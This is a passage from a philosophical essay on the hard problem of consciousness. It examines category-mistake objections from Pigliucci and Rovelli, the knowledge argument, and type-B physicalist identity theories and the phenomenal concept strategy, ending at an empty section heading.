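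His answer also reflects his view that people and other animals see, think and feel, but their brains do not. Neuroscientists who say that the brain thinks have, in his opinion, only replaced Descartes's soul with the brain. This may be a fair criticism of how some of them write, but Chalmers can restate his question about the whole animal and ask why a creature with eyes and a nervous system of this kind has any experience when it detects a predator.

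Hacker would deny that this question remains once we have explained how the animal came to see. But the steps in his story that evolution clearly explains are functions, such as detecting light, avoiding predators and attending to movement, and Chalmers counts explaining them among the easy problems. The story explains experience only if a creature that performs these functions is thereby sentient, just as colleges organised in the right way are thereby a university. Hacker may be right about that, but Ryle's charge lacked this premise, and Hacker needs an argument for it that does not depend on the word "like".

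## The claim that the problem confuses explaining an experience with having one

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist, argues that the hard problem rests on a category mistake. He thinks that people who believe in the problem expect a scientific explanation of an experience to supply the experience itself, which no explanation could do. His argument does not rely on the grammar of "like". The physicist Carlo Rovelli rejects the problem for a related reason. Both accept that experience is real and expect science to be able to account for it.

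### Triangles and bicycles

In *What Hard Problem?*, Pigliucci (2013) uses the question of what colour triangles are as an example of a category mistake. Triangles have sides and angles but no colour, though a listener might suspect that the person asking has a deep insight into geometry. Pigliucci thinks the hard problem seems deep in the same way.

He then divides the question of how and why we have experience between two groups of scientists. Why experience exists is a question for evolutionary biologists, who already have a good account of why animals have hearts. He doubts that they will answer it soon, and they may never answer it, because fossils reveal little about consciousness and there are few if any species to compare ourselves with. How experience is possible is a question for neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, just as how the heart works is a question for anatomists and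 molecular biologists.

Pigliucci expects Chalmers and Nagel to complain, even when this work is finished, that nobody has told them what it is like to be a bat. He replies that what it is like to be a bat is an experience, and that explanations and experiences are "completely independent categories", like colours and triangles. He argues that a person could have a complete explanation of how and why it is possible to be someone else and still not experience being them. He calls it incoherent to demand that the explanation include the experience.

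He returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The Hard Problem is a category mistake*, published in his newsletter Figs in Winter. This time he imagines someone who has read every book about cycling and knows the biomechanics of balance, the physics of angular momentum and the best cadence for climbing hills. This person will probably fall over when trying to ride a bicycle, but nobody would conclude that the books had left something out. The reader knows a great deal about cycling but does not know how to cycle. Ryle introduced this distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

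According to Pigliucci, someone who knows everything about how the brain responds to red, but has never seen red, is in the same position as the reader of cycling books. A description of seeing red is not a case of seeing red, just as a chemical account of coffee is not the smell of coffee. He therefore separates the question of what happens when someone has an experience, which scientists can answer, from the question of what the experience is like, which a person can answer only by having it. Leaving the second question unanswered does not make a scientific answer to the first incomplete.

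Patricia Churchland made much the same point in a January 2020 remark reproduced on the blog Why Evolution Is True. She wrote that knowing everything about pregnancy from books does not make anyone pregnant, because becoming pregnant requires a particular causal path, as does seeing red.

Pigliucci doesn't intend this argument to explain experience away. He disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls consciousness an illusion, because he thinks consciousness uses too much energy and does too much cognitive work to be one. He also disagrees with Churchland, despite their similar arguments, because he thinks we can't and shouldn't replace concepts such as pain with descriptions of neural processes. He sides with the philosopher John Searle, who said that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

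These commitments make Pigliucci's position harder to defend than Dennett's. Someone who thinks that experience only seems to exist has to explain why it seems to, whereas Pigliucci has to hold that experience exists just as it appears and that biologists and neuroscientists can still explain all of it.

### What Mary learns

Pigliucci criticizes Chalmers, but the argument about knowing everything about red except what it looks like, which philosophers call the knowledge argument, comes from Frank Jackson, who published it in 1982. Jackson meant his thought experiment about Mary as an argument against physicalism, whereas Chalmers used it as an illustration. In a common version, Mary leaves the black-and-white room where she has studied her textbooks and sees a ripe tomato.

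1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. So some fact about colour vision is not a physical fact, and physicalism is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions behind this reasoning. One is that Mary could learn the complete physical truth in her room. Another is that she gains new information when she leaves, rather than just representing old information in a new way. Jackson later disavowed the argument and explained why in two papers, both included in *There's Something About Mary*, a collection discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

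The bicycle example suggests a way to reject premise 3. Perhaps Mary's textbooks contained every fact, and she lacked a skill, like the reader of cycling books. Laurence Nemirow developed this reply in his 1979 doctoral dissertation, and David Lewis made it famous. Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who have never tasted Vegemite do not know what it tastes like, and lessons in physics and physiology will not help them. Lewis held that knowing what it is like consists in having certain abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Nobody should have expected lessons to impart these abilities. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists them as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

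On Lewis's account, to gain information is to rule out a possibility that was open before. If Mary gained information by seeing the tomato, there would have to be two possibilities that were alike in every physical respect but differed in what red looks like. Lewis said that granting this "would be defeat" for the materialist, so he denied that Mary gains information.

Lewis used an imaginary machine to show how someone could gain an ability without gaining information. One part of the machine stores statements and reasons with them. Another part makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. If the machine has only a full description of a pattern, it has the information but no template. Once shown the pattern, it gains a template and can recognise the pattern, but it gains no new information. Lewis suggested that people "might be rather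 like that".

Some philosophers object that knowing how is itself a kind of knowing that. On this view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. The cyclist would then have lacked a fact, and so would Mary. Stoljar discusses this objection in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) and suggests that Lewis can answer it. A point made by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a possible answer. By "information" Lewis most probably meant what rules out possible worlds, and he did not claim that Mary gains only abilities. He could therefore allow that she learns something people would ordinarily call a fact, as long as it rules out no possibility that the physical facts had left open.

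The more serious objection is that someone can know what red looks like without having Lewis's abilities. If Mary cannot form mental images and forgets the colour as soon as she looks away, she can't imagine red, remember it or recognise it next time, but she surely knows what it looks like while she is staring at the tomato. Lewis could say that she has some very short-lived ability, though it is hard to name one other than the ability to see what is in front of her. The comparison with cycling also seems incomplete, because a person who learns to ride can do something new, whereas Mary seems to have found out something about everyone who has ever looked at a tomato.

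Earl Conee, another critic of the ability reply, proposed in 1994 that Mary gains acquaintance. Besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things, we can know a thing by encountering it directly, as we know a city by visiting it. Conee held that experiencing a quality is the most direct way of apprehending it. Mary knew all the facts about experiences of red but had never had one. Pigliucci seems to have this in mind when he says that the question of what an experience is like "is in the business of acquaintance". The bicycle example fits Lewis's view rather than Conee's, and the two views are rivals, but either would let Pigliucci reject premise 3.

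One problem with Conee's reply is that acquaintance seems to give us knowledge of facts. Once Mary has seen the tomato, she can think, "So this is what other people experience when they look at tomatoes." That appears to be a true thought about other people that she could not have had in her room. The philosopher Philip Goff, who defends panpsychism, makes this point in *Putting Consciousness First*, his replies to critics. He says that attending to our experience gives us information that we cannot convey in the language of physical science. This goes further than the claim that reading neuroscience will not give a colour-blind neuroscientist an experience of red.

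In February 2026, Goff put a similar question to the philosopher Walter Veit about a neuroscientist who has been blind from birth. She will never know what it is like to see red, and Goff asked whether this isn't something about the experience itself that third-person science cannot discern. In December, Veit published their exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026) and judged that neither of them had really won.

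Pigliucci's wording makes him more vulnerable to Goff's objection than he needs to be. He says that "what is it like to have that experience?" is a question and that having the experience answers it. But someone who gets an answer to a question normally learns something true. If Mary learns a truth about seeing red, her textbooks did not contain all the truths about seeing red. Pigliucci could withdraw this wording and say, with Churchland, that Mary has only undergone something new, as a woman does when she becomes pregnant. He would then have to account for Mary's new thought about other people. The most promising account is that she is thinking of an old fact in a new way, but this is the type-B physicalist's reply to Jackson, and neither the bicycle analogy nor the appeal to acquaintance is enough to establish it.

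### Rovelli's two perspectives

Carlo Rovelli is known for his work on quantum gravity. In May 2026 the magazine *Noema* published his essay *There Is No 'Hard Problem Of Consciousness'*, in which he treats belief in the problem as a remnant of the medieval division between body and soul. He compares consciousness to thunderstorms, which are hard to understand because they are complicated, not because they are outside nature.

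Rovelli first questions Chalmers's claim that a gap will remain, asking how anyone can know now what we would understand if we understood something we currently do not. Churchland raised a similar doubt in 1996, in a passage that Why Evolution Is True quotes. Before 1953, she wrote, many people thought that biologists would have to learn how proteins fold before they could explain how parents pass traits to their offspring, and considered inheritance the harder problem by far. The pairing of bases in DNA then provided the basic explanation of inheritance, while protein folding remained unsolved.

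This is a good reason to distrust guesses about which scientific problem will prove harder, but Chalmers does not rely on such a guess. His argument from structure and dynamics is meant to cover any future physics. Rovelli therefore needs to find a flaw in that argument, and his remarks about perspective can be read as an attempt to do so.

Rovelli says we often imagine science as a description of an objective world from somewhere outside it. This picture already separates the subject who knows from the world that is known. The gap between them is then no surprise, since "we have introduced it upfront". He thinks the picture is wrong because people are part of the world they describe. Their theories are tools that help them find their way around in it, and scientific knowledge is itself a way of organising experience. He concludes that we don't have to derive experience from a scientific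 picture of something else, because the scientific picture was already about experience.

On this view, first-person and third-person accounts describe the same event. When someone sees red, the event in her brain affects that brain in one way and an outside observer in another. Rovelli says it would be strange if the event appeared the same from both positions. "Red", understood as the name of an experience, refers to the process we usually undergo when we see, remember or think about the colour. He sees no more need to explain why red looks red than why a cat looks like a cat.

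On this view, experience is still real, just as sunsets remained real after people learned that the Earth turns and the sun doesn't go down. Rovelli also says that we arrive at mental processes by subtracting from a complete physical account, not by adding to it. When we describe someone as sad, we pick out what matters about a complicated physical process and ignore the rest.

Rovelli does not use the term "category mistake", but much of what he says agrees with Pigliucci. Both think the difference between having an experience and describing one is ordinary and harmless, and both reject Chalmers's zombie argument. But Pigliucci complains that Chalmers conflates explanation and experience, while Rovelli complains that he separates them. Pigliucci thinks it is incoherent to expect an explanation to include an experience. Rovelli thinks the hard problem depends on a false assumption, so it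 is closest to what Magidor describes as a failed presupposition. Rovelli is willing to call some philosophical questions meaningless, including the question of what the ultimate ground of everything is (*Carlo Rovelli takes aim at analytic philosophy's naive realism*, a 2026 interview). But his main objection to Chalmers is that Chalmers assumes what he is trying to prove.

The two critics would probably also disagree about Mary. Pigliucci thinks there is a question she cannot answer until she has seen red. Rovelli says no argument rules out an outside observer who could describe everything that happens in us equally well, using other names. If such a description is possible, seeing the tomato puts Mary in a new relation to a kind of event she had already described in full.

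Goff had answered an earlier article in which Rovelli appealed to his own relational interpretation of quantum mechanics. According to Goff, the word "perspective" has two meanings. In relational quantum mechanics, a system has a perspective in the sense that the theory describes systems only in relation to one another. This is true of any physical system, including a stone. In the other sense, having a perspective means having experience, which does not follow from having a perspective in the first sense. Goff adds that even if relational physics could explain why experiences belong to a subject, it would not explain their qualities, such as the smell of coffee.

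The same objection applies to the *Noema* essay, although the essay does not depend on quantum mechanics. A change inside a thermostat affects the thermostat and a person watching it in different ways, but few people would infer that the thermostat feels anything. Rovelli says that events in the brain "appear differently from different perspectives". This is true of the thermostat too if "appear" only means "have effects". If it means that someone experiences the events, Rovelli is assuming what Chalmers wants explained.

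In Mind Matters' *Can We Talk the Hard Problem of Consciousness Out of Existence?*, the journalist Denyse O'Leary made a similar criticism of the *Noema* essay. She wrote that the inner and outer perspectives Rovelli mentions are consciousness, so he cannot use them to dispose of the problem. She also argued that they are not material because nobody can weigh or measure them. This argument is less convincing, since the same is true of weighing a chess opening.

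### Why is there any experience to have?

Chalmers's best reply to both critics is that he never asked for an explanation that is itself an experience. In a passage that Pigliucci has quoted, Chalmers asks, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" One could answer this without giving anyone a new experience. People with toothache already have the experience, but they don't learn from it why damage to a tooth hurts, which is the kind of question Chalmers wants answered.

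Chalmers wants an account of the brain from which someone could work out that its owner has experiences, as Mary could work out the facts about genes from the facts about DNA. Pigliucci's examples make this harder to see. He says that a chemical account of coffee is not the smell of coffee, and that a description of an earthquake is not the terror of feeling the ground move. Both claims are true, but the smell and the terror are themselves experiences, so they are further instances of what is in dispute.

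In *The Impossibly Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Jorrit Jan Walinga uses a thought experiment to separate explaining an experience from having one. Walinga imagines a "supermind" that has an experience whenever it thinks about the brain process responsible for that experience. If it studied the brain processes involved in seeing red, it would see red, so Mary's room would be no obstacle to it. The supermind therefore has everything that Pigliucci accuses Chalmers of demanding, but it still could not answer Chalmers's question of why there are conscious processes in the first place.

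Shermer (2026) holds the view that Pigliucci attacks. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, he says that the only way to have the full experience of being a dolphin is to be a dolphin, and that this is what people call the hard problem. Pigliucci's objection works well against this formulation, but not against the one Tony Sobrado gives in a conversation with Goff, *On the Mind-Body Problem* (2026). Sobrado asks why some physical things, like brains, are conscious while others, like rocks, are not. Answering that question would not require anyone to find out what it is like to be something else.

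Pigliucci can respond that he has dealt with this question too, by assigning it to evolutionary biologists and neuroscientists. In the article that Why Evolution Is True discusses, he says that the hard problem dissolves into the easy ones, and that nothing will be left once scientists have solved those. He also argues that anyone who calls consciousness irreducible either begs the question, by simply stipulating that it is, or argues from ignorance, by inferring it from the failure of science to explain consciousness so far.

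The dilemma leaves out Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics. Pigliucci may reject that argument, but it is neither a stipulation nor an appeal to the current state of science.

Handing the question to evolutionary biologists raises the same difficulty as Hacker's story about the evolution of eyes. Natural selection favours a trait because of what it does, so it accounts for experience only if exercising abilities such as attention and memory involves having experience. Pigliucci seems to assume that it does when he says that consciousness does important cognitive work. He may be right, but he has not argued for it, and neither the triangle example nor the bicycle example supports it.

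A better answer for Rovelli is that if an experience is a process in the brain, there are not two things whose connection needs explaining. Asking why the process comes with the experience is then like asking why it comes with itself. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, describes Rovelli's view this way in *There Is A Soul, But Not A Transcendent One*, writing that experience is the name of what happens in us and "not something else". Rovelli's evidence is that people once thought the heavens differed in kind from the Earth, and living things from inanimate matter, and both differences turned out not to be fundamental. This gives some reason to expect that experience will also turn out to be physical. It does not show that Chalmers's question is confused, because people who asked what distinguished living things from dead matter were asking a sensible question, and biologists answered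 it.

Walinga holds a view close to Rovelli's but finds a category mistake in a different place. If a computer simulates mice in a maze, Walinga thinks the question of whether changes in the ones and zeroes cause the mice to exist is malformed, because the mice and the ones and zeroes are the same thing described at different levels. The better question is which changes in the ones and zeroes count as mice. On this view, the physical and the mental are likewise "two sides of the same coin", so we should not ask how one causes the other.

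Chalmers can accept this correction by dropping the phrase "give rise to" and asking why some physical processes are experiences and others are not. Walinga admits that the comparison has a limit. We get from the ones and zeroes to the mice by describing the same thing on a larger scale, but we get from someone else's brain to her experience by imagining how we would feel in her place. This is a problem for Rovelli, who says that the mind is the behaviour of the brain "properly described in a high-level language". A programmer who knew enough about the ones and zeroes could work out where the mice were without ever having been a mouse, but nobody has shown how to do the same for experience.

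### The charge turned round

Some opponents of physicalism say that the physicalists are the ones making the category mistake. In *Position*, a conference paper about whether it is permissible to switch off a machine that seems sentient, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) direct this charge at an argument from the predictive power of physics. According to that argument, physical laws can in principle be used to predict the later states of any physical system from its earlier ones. A brain is a physical system, so a future neuroscientist could measure the brain of someone looking at a rose and predict that her vocal cords will produce the words "I am experiencing the beautiful redness of red". The physicalist concludes that nothing is left to explain.

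Bekkers and Ciaunica accept the prediction but reject the conclusion, because it mistakes predicting behaviour for explaining experience. They point out that we can easily imagine an automaton that says "I see red" when its sensors detect light of a certain wavelength. The neuroscientist has described a much more complicated system, but has not explained why any feeling should accompany the processing. In Bekkers and Ciaunica's terms, physics describes how the parts of a system interact, and experience is what the system is for itself.

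This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a successful prediction of what people say as an explanation of what they feel, and it repeats Chalmers's old complaint about a bait-and-switch. But it will not persuade a type-A physicalist, who thinks that seeing red is a matter of what a system does. On that view, the automaton doesn't see red because it does so few of the things people do when they see red, and a complete account of those things would leave nothing out. Bekkers and Ciaunica have to assume that experience is distinct from function, much as Pigliucci has to assume that it is not.

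Bekkers and Ciaunica also compare physical explanations of consciousness to a perfect computer simulation of a rainstorm. The simulation could predict every raindrop and flash of lightning, but it would never be wet, and they say that a physical account of the brain likewise never explains why there is a feeling of pain. Pigliucci's objection is right here, because the simulation's dryness doesn't stop scientists from explaining why water is wet. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that wetness is reducible to the behaviour of H2O molecules. Their case therefore depends on the claim that experience, unlike wetness, cannot be reduced to physical processes, and the simulation's dryness does not support that claim.

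They acknowledge that a physicalist can consistently say that the feeling is the brain process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. But they object that this treats the quality of our own experience, which they consider the most certain thing we know, as reducible to the workings of the brain. They prefer to take experience as fundamental and the living body as its outward appearance.

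## Physicalists who identify experience with brain processes

The British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place used the comparison with lightning in 1956, when he proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain. Physicalists who follow him, whom Chalmers calls type B, accept that nobody could work out from a description of a brain alone that its owner is in pain, but they deny that this makes the pain something over and above the brain process. The London philosopher David Papineau, who holds this view, has described it as the standard one among materialist philosophers of mind.

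### Clouds, lightning and after-images

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, Place agreed with Ryle that to believe or want something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. He did not think this account worked for sensations and mental images, which seemed to him to be inner processes of some kind. He wanted to show that one can accept inner processes without becoming a dualist.

Most philosophers at the time thought that logic alone ruled out identifying a sensation with a brain process. People can describe their aches without knowing that they have brains, and it is not self-contradictory to say that someone is in pain while nothing is going on in his head. Place accepted both points, but thought they showed only that "pain" does not mean "brain process". We use "is" to give a definition in "A square is an equilateral rectangle", but in "His table is an old packing case" we use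 it to say what the table consists of, which we have to find out by looking. The table and the packing case are the same object, even though the words "table" and "packing case" have unconnected meanings.

Place also explained that when two expressions differ in meaning, people infer that they describe different things because this inference usually works. He suggested that if every table were a packing case, we would come to treat tables as a kind of packing case, just as we treat red as a kind of colour. So when two expressions keep separate meanings, the things they describe can normally occur separately. The exceptions are cases where nobody can make both observations at once. A cloud looks like a fleecy mass with a changing shape from a distance and like a mist of droplets from inside. An observer close enough to see the droplets cannot see the shape, so the two descriptions have stayed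 separate in meaning, although a cloud is only a mass of droplets. Place thought that having a sensation and observing a brain process were another such pair.

U. T. Place did not think that a correlation between consciousness and a brain process would show that they are identical, since the tides follow the moon and nobody identifies the two. We identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because the motion explains why people report a flash. Similarly, we could identify consciousness with a brain process if that process explained what people report when they introspect.

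Place's test is too easy to pass. Explaining people's reports is one of Chalmers's easy problems. He thinks that every physical event has a physical cause, so he expects brain processes to explain all such reports. He could therefore agree that brain processes pass the test and still deny that experiences are brain processes.

Place also accused his opponents of a conceptual mistake, which he called the "phenomenological fallacy". The physiologist Charles Sherrington had traced the path of sunlight through the eye to the cortex and found nothing in it to explain the bright disc that a person sees. According to Place, this kind of puzzlement comes from supposing that people who describe how things look are describing objects on an internal cinema screen. Suppose someone reports a green after-image. Nothing in front of her or in her brain is green, so she seems to be describing a green object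 that isn't physical. Place replied that she is saying only that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light.

Place's point about the after-image is a good answer to anyone who believes in green inner objects, and it resembles Ryle's complaint about treating the mind as a second machine. But Chalmers is asking about the experience rather than an object it contains, so he can accept everything Place says about the after-image and still ask why the brain process comes with any experience, and why with one of that sort.

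### Smart's danglers

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher who had encouraged Place, gave a positive reason for accepting the identity in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Science seemed to him to show that everything is an arrangement of physical parts. If sensations merely accompanied brain processes, they would be the one exception, and special laws would have to tie them to the brain. Smart called such sensations "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from the philosopher Herbert Feigl, because they would hang from the rest of nature by these laws and do nothing.

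Smart considered the reply that such laws might be new as the laws of electromagnetism once were, a comparison Chalmers drew 36 years later. He expected new basic laws to relate simple things, such as particles. A basic law connecting an experience with billions of neurons in a particular arrangement would be unlike anything in science. This is a fair objection to Chalmers's principle that functional organisation fixes experience, if that principle is basic. Chalmers hopes to derive it from something simpler, but has only sketched what that might be.

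One objection that Smart answered is close to the charge that the identity theory makes a category mistake. Molecules moving in the brain have a speed and a path, but it sounds like nonsense to ask how fast someone's experience of yellow is, or whether it goes in a circle. Smart replied that "experience" and "brain process" follow different rules of use, just as "somebody" and "the doctor" do, but may still refer to the same thing. If they do, we can adopt a convention that lets us call an experience swift. His reply shows that we can infer little from a sentence sounding odd, and it applies equally to those who dismiss the hard problem because of how it sounds.

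Smart was least confident in his reply to an objection from the philosopher Max Black. The Morning Star is the Evening Star, but people pick out that one planet by two properties, its appearance in the morning and in the evening. If a sensation is a brain process, we presumably also pick it out by two properties. One is physical, but the one by which we recognise the sensation from the inside might not be. Smart tried to describe sensations without mentioning any such property. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. This description is "topic-neutral", meaning it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when the doctor is. Smart's reply works only if people can notice that two things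 are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that they can.

Chalmers credits Place and Smart with seeing that identifying a sensation with a brain process must be justified by showing that the process fits the concept of the sensation. But if the concept of an orange sensation is just the concept of a state that orange things cause, nothing remains to be explained once we have found that state, and the view is then type-A physicalism. Later type-B physicalists mostly gave up this analysis of the concept but kept the identity.

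### Does an identity need explaining?

Papineau thinks the identity needs no such support. As he points out in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (2010), someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens might ask why he had two names, or why nobody had mentioned it before, but not why he was Clemens. There is nothing to explain, because he could not have been anyone else. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the right process turns out to be), there is nothing to explain about why it is, because it could not have been anything else.

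Evidence that experiences are brain processes can come from finding that the two always occur together. Papineau also relies on an argument about causes.

1. Pains have physical effects, such as wincing.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Winces do not have two separate and sufficient causes, one physical and one not.
4. So pain is a physical process.

This argument is the strongest reason for accepting type-B physicalism, and it is especially awkward for Chalmers because he accepts line 2. He can avoid the conclusion by denying line 1, but then he must accept that experience has no effect on what people do, a consequence he called at least very odd.

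Two of the people Chalmers replied to in 1997 also relied on an identity. In *Function and phenomenology* (1995), Tom Clark recommended the hypothesis that experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, because he considered it the simplest. Valerie Hardcastle compared people who ask why brain processes could not have gone on without consciousness with people who ask why water could not have been made of something else. Chalmers answered that her comparison runs in the wrong direction. Even if something other than H2O could have been water, the facts about H2O guarantee that there is water here. Hardcastle needed to show that the facts about the brain guarantee experience.

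Chalmers's main objection is that all other identities above the level of basic physics can be derived. He illustrates such a derivation by comparison with the gene.

1. A gene is, roughly, whatever encodes and transmits hereditary characteristics.
2. Certain stretches of DNA encode and transmit hereditary characteristics.
3. So those stretches of DNA are genes.

Anyone who has the concept of a gene knows that genes are whatever passes on inherited traits, and it follows from the physical facts about DNA and reproduction that DNA does this. Similarly, we can learn from the facts about the brain that a certain process follows injury and leads to wincing and complaint. To conclude that this process is pain, we also need the premise that pain is whatever does these things. A type-A physicalist can say that this premise is part of the concept of pain. Type-B physicalists deny that it is, so they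 have to add the identity as a further assumption. Redefining "pain" as the name of the brain process would not help them, because they would then be assuming the identity they want to derive.

Chalmers thinks that someone with all the physical facts and the relevant concepts could derive even "Twain is Clemens". The identity of pain with a brain process would be the only identity that had to be accepted as a brute fact. Elsewhere in science, he says, only the fundamental laws are accepted this way. He concludes that Clark and Hardcastle have a theory with the same structure as his own, and merely call the link between brain processes and experience an "identity" where he calls it a "law".

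Some type-A physicalists agree with him. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls type-B physicalism property dualism in disguise. He later added that he meant only type-B physicalists who leave the identity between experience and brain processes unexplained.

Papineau disputes the claim that other identities are derivable. He says no one can derive from the physical facts that today is Tuesday, because "today" has no descriptive content to work from, yet nobody finds it mysterious that today is Tuesday. He doubts that even "water is H2O" can be derived in Chalmers's way. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that reductive explanation does not require this kind of derivation, and Chalmers and Jackson replied in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that it does.

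Papineau also argues that the only thing a derivation could add to an identity discovered by experiment is an explanation of the identity itself, and that identities do not need explaining. Water expands when it freezes, and so does H2O. This is evidence that they are the same, whether or not expansion on freezing is part of the concept of water. Once researchers have good evidence that pain is C-fibre firing, they can explain why injury causes pain by explaining why injury makes C-fibres fire.

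The example of Tuesday does not help him much. Chalmers (2006) observes in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that this kind of ignorance depends on one's point of view. A woman who knows every physical fact may not know which of the days described is today. A historian who looks back on her life with the same facts does not share this ignorance, but could still not know what her toothache was like.

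Papineau is more convincing about what an identity can do. Chalmers is right that neither a brute identity nor a brute law tells us why C-fibre firing feels like pain. But they have different implications for what pain can cause. A law would connect the firing with something else, which would have nothing left to cause in a causally closed physical world. If the firing is the pain, the pain causes everything that the firing causes, including what people say about it.

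### Two concepts of one property

Type-B physicalists still have to explain why this identity seems so much stranger than "water is H2O". Many answer that we have a special way of thinking about our own experiences. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that someone gains by having that experience, and the "phenomenal concept strategy" is the attempt to explain the apparent gap between brain processes and experience by how such concepts work. If it succeeds, the gap is between two ways of thinking about one property.

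The standard source is Brian Loar's 1990 paper *Phenomenal States*, in which he proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Someone who has often walked in a desert may be able to recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing anything about its biology, while a botanist has a theoretical concept of the same plant. The walker recognises the cactus by its look, which is a different property from being that kind of cactus, whereas we recognise a pain by the pain itself. Loar could therefore answer Black's objection, because we need no further property to pick out the pain.

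In *Reducing the Phenomenal*, Peter Carruthers explains why he abandoned a similar view. When Jackson's Mary first sees a colour, she can think "So this is what it is like", but nobody can recognise something the first time they encounter it.

Papineau has compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. A sentence can mention a word by containing it in quotation marks, and a phenomenal concept may refer to an experience by containing it, in the form "that state" followed by the state itself. Katalin Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) argues for a version of this idea. On her account, when someone thinks about the pain she is now having, the pain is part of the thought, which is why the thought is about pain. Thoughts about other people's pains, or about her own past pains, depend on thoughts of this basic kind.

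Balog uses this account to explain the gap. The concept of water is tied to descriptions of what water does, so information about H2O can show that H2O fits them. A phenomenal concept gets its reference from the experience it contains, without a description. So however much someone learns about neurons, she can't work out from her concept of pain that it refers to their firing, and she will always be able to imagine the neurons firing without the pain. Both would be true even if pain were identical to the firing.

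Papineau thinks people sense a gap because they cannot bring themselves to believe the identity, not because they lack a derivation. He suspects that this disbelief comes partly from what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When people think "Seeing red is such-and-such activity in the visual cortex", they may imagine red during the first half of the sentence but nothing similar during the second, so the second half seems to leave the experience out. But a thought can refer to an experience without containing one, just as the word "fire" refers to something hot without being hot itself.

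Pär Sundström objects that "Seeing red is John's most salient current experience" also involves an experience on only one side of the identity, yet nobody finds it hard to believe. Papineau replies that we may imagine red on both sides, or on neither, and says the matter needs empirical study. Until it is studied, the antipathetic fallacy is a plausible guess about human psychology.

### Chalmers's dilemma

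Chalmers argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can do what physicalists need. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world. Let C be the claim that our phenomenal concepts have whatever special feature the physicalist proposes. Let E describe our epistemic situation, that is, which of our beliefs about experience are true and which amount to substantial knowledge. The strategy requires P to explain C, and C to explain E. Chalmers's argument against it, in shortened form, is as follows.

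1. We can conceive of P being true and E false.
2. If so, we can conceive either of P without C or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P does not explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C does not explain E.
5. So either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

Line 1 is the claim that a zombie, as we conceive of it, would not know what we know. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious only in a functional sense, and the other insists that there is more to it. Type-B physicalists think the second speaker would be right if the two were people, but the first seems to be right about zombies. Lines 3 and 4 concern explanations that make it transparent why something is so. Chalmers thinks that once we have such an explanation, we cannot conceive of things being otherwise.

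Chalmers applies the dilemma to the quotational account by imagining an engineer who builds a system that can embed one of its internal states in a representation of the form "that state". If she replaced the state with one made of different material that does the same job, she would not expect the system to detect the change, so it apparently knows nothing about what the state is like in itself. Physics can explain such a concept, but the concept does not explain our knowledge of pain. If she instead assumes that the embedded state is a pain, the account may explain our knowledge, but it takes the pain for granted. He makes the second objection to Loar, who never explains how a neural state could present itself to someone so directly.

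A physicalist could deny line 1. Chalmers reads Papineau as holding that a silicon duplicate without experience would have knowledge analogous to ours. Balog argued in 1999 that when a zombie says it is conscious, it refers to one of its brain states and speaks truly. Chalmers replies that people who conceive of a zombie imagine a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, not one with an equally rich inner life of another kind. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, criticises the reasoning behind line 1, arguing that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies cannot share our epistemic situation.

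In 2012 Balog took a different approach and accepted that no single description of phenomenal concepts both lets P explain why people have them and explains how people know what experience is like. If we describe the concept of pain physically, as one neural state that contains another, P explains why people have such concepts, but the description does not explain how they know what pain is like. If we describe it as a concept that contains a pain, the description explains that knowledge, but P does not make it transparent why people have such concepts. Balog argues that these may be two descriptions of the same fact. Whether one fact transparently explains another can depend on how we describe them, so an explanatory gap need not reflect a difference in what exists. To conclude that it does, Chalmers needs the principle that explanatory gaps reveal such differences, which the strategy was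 designed to challenge.

Balog is right that the dilemma does not refute physicalism, but Chalmers claims only that the strategy gives physicalism no support. He says the most reasonable response for a type-B physicalist is to accept a further gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts. Balog's answer also makes the strategy less attractive. The strategy appealed to physicalists because it offered a physical explanation of the gap in place of a physical explanation of experience. On her account, the description that explains our knowledge of pain has to mention pain, and nobody can derive that description from physics.

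Balog considers the result a stalemate, in which each side can defeat the other if allowed to keep its own starting assumption. She thinks no experiment could settle the matter, and that philosophers will have to compare the overall simplicity and explanatory power of the two views. Smart said much the same in 1959, when he compared the dualist with Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory required a vast number of brute facts. The comparison is a little unfair to Chalmers, who hopes for a few simple laws, but the argument about causes gives physicalism an advantage when the two views are judged this way.

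### The step from concepts to properties

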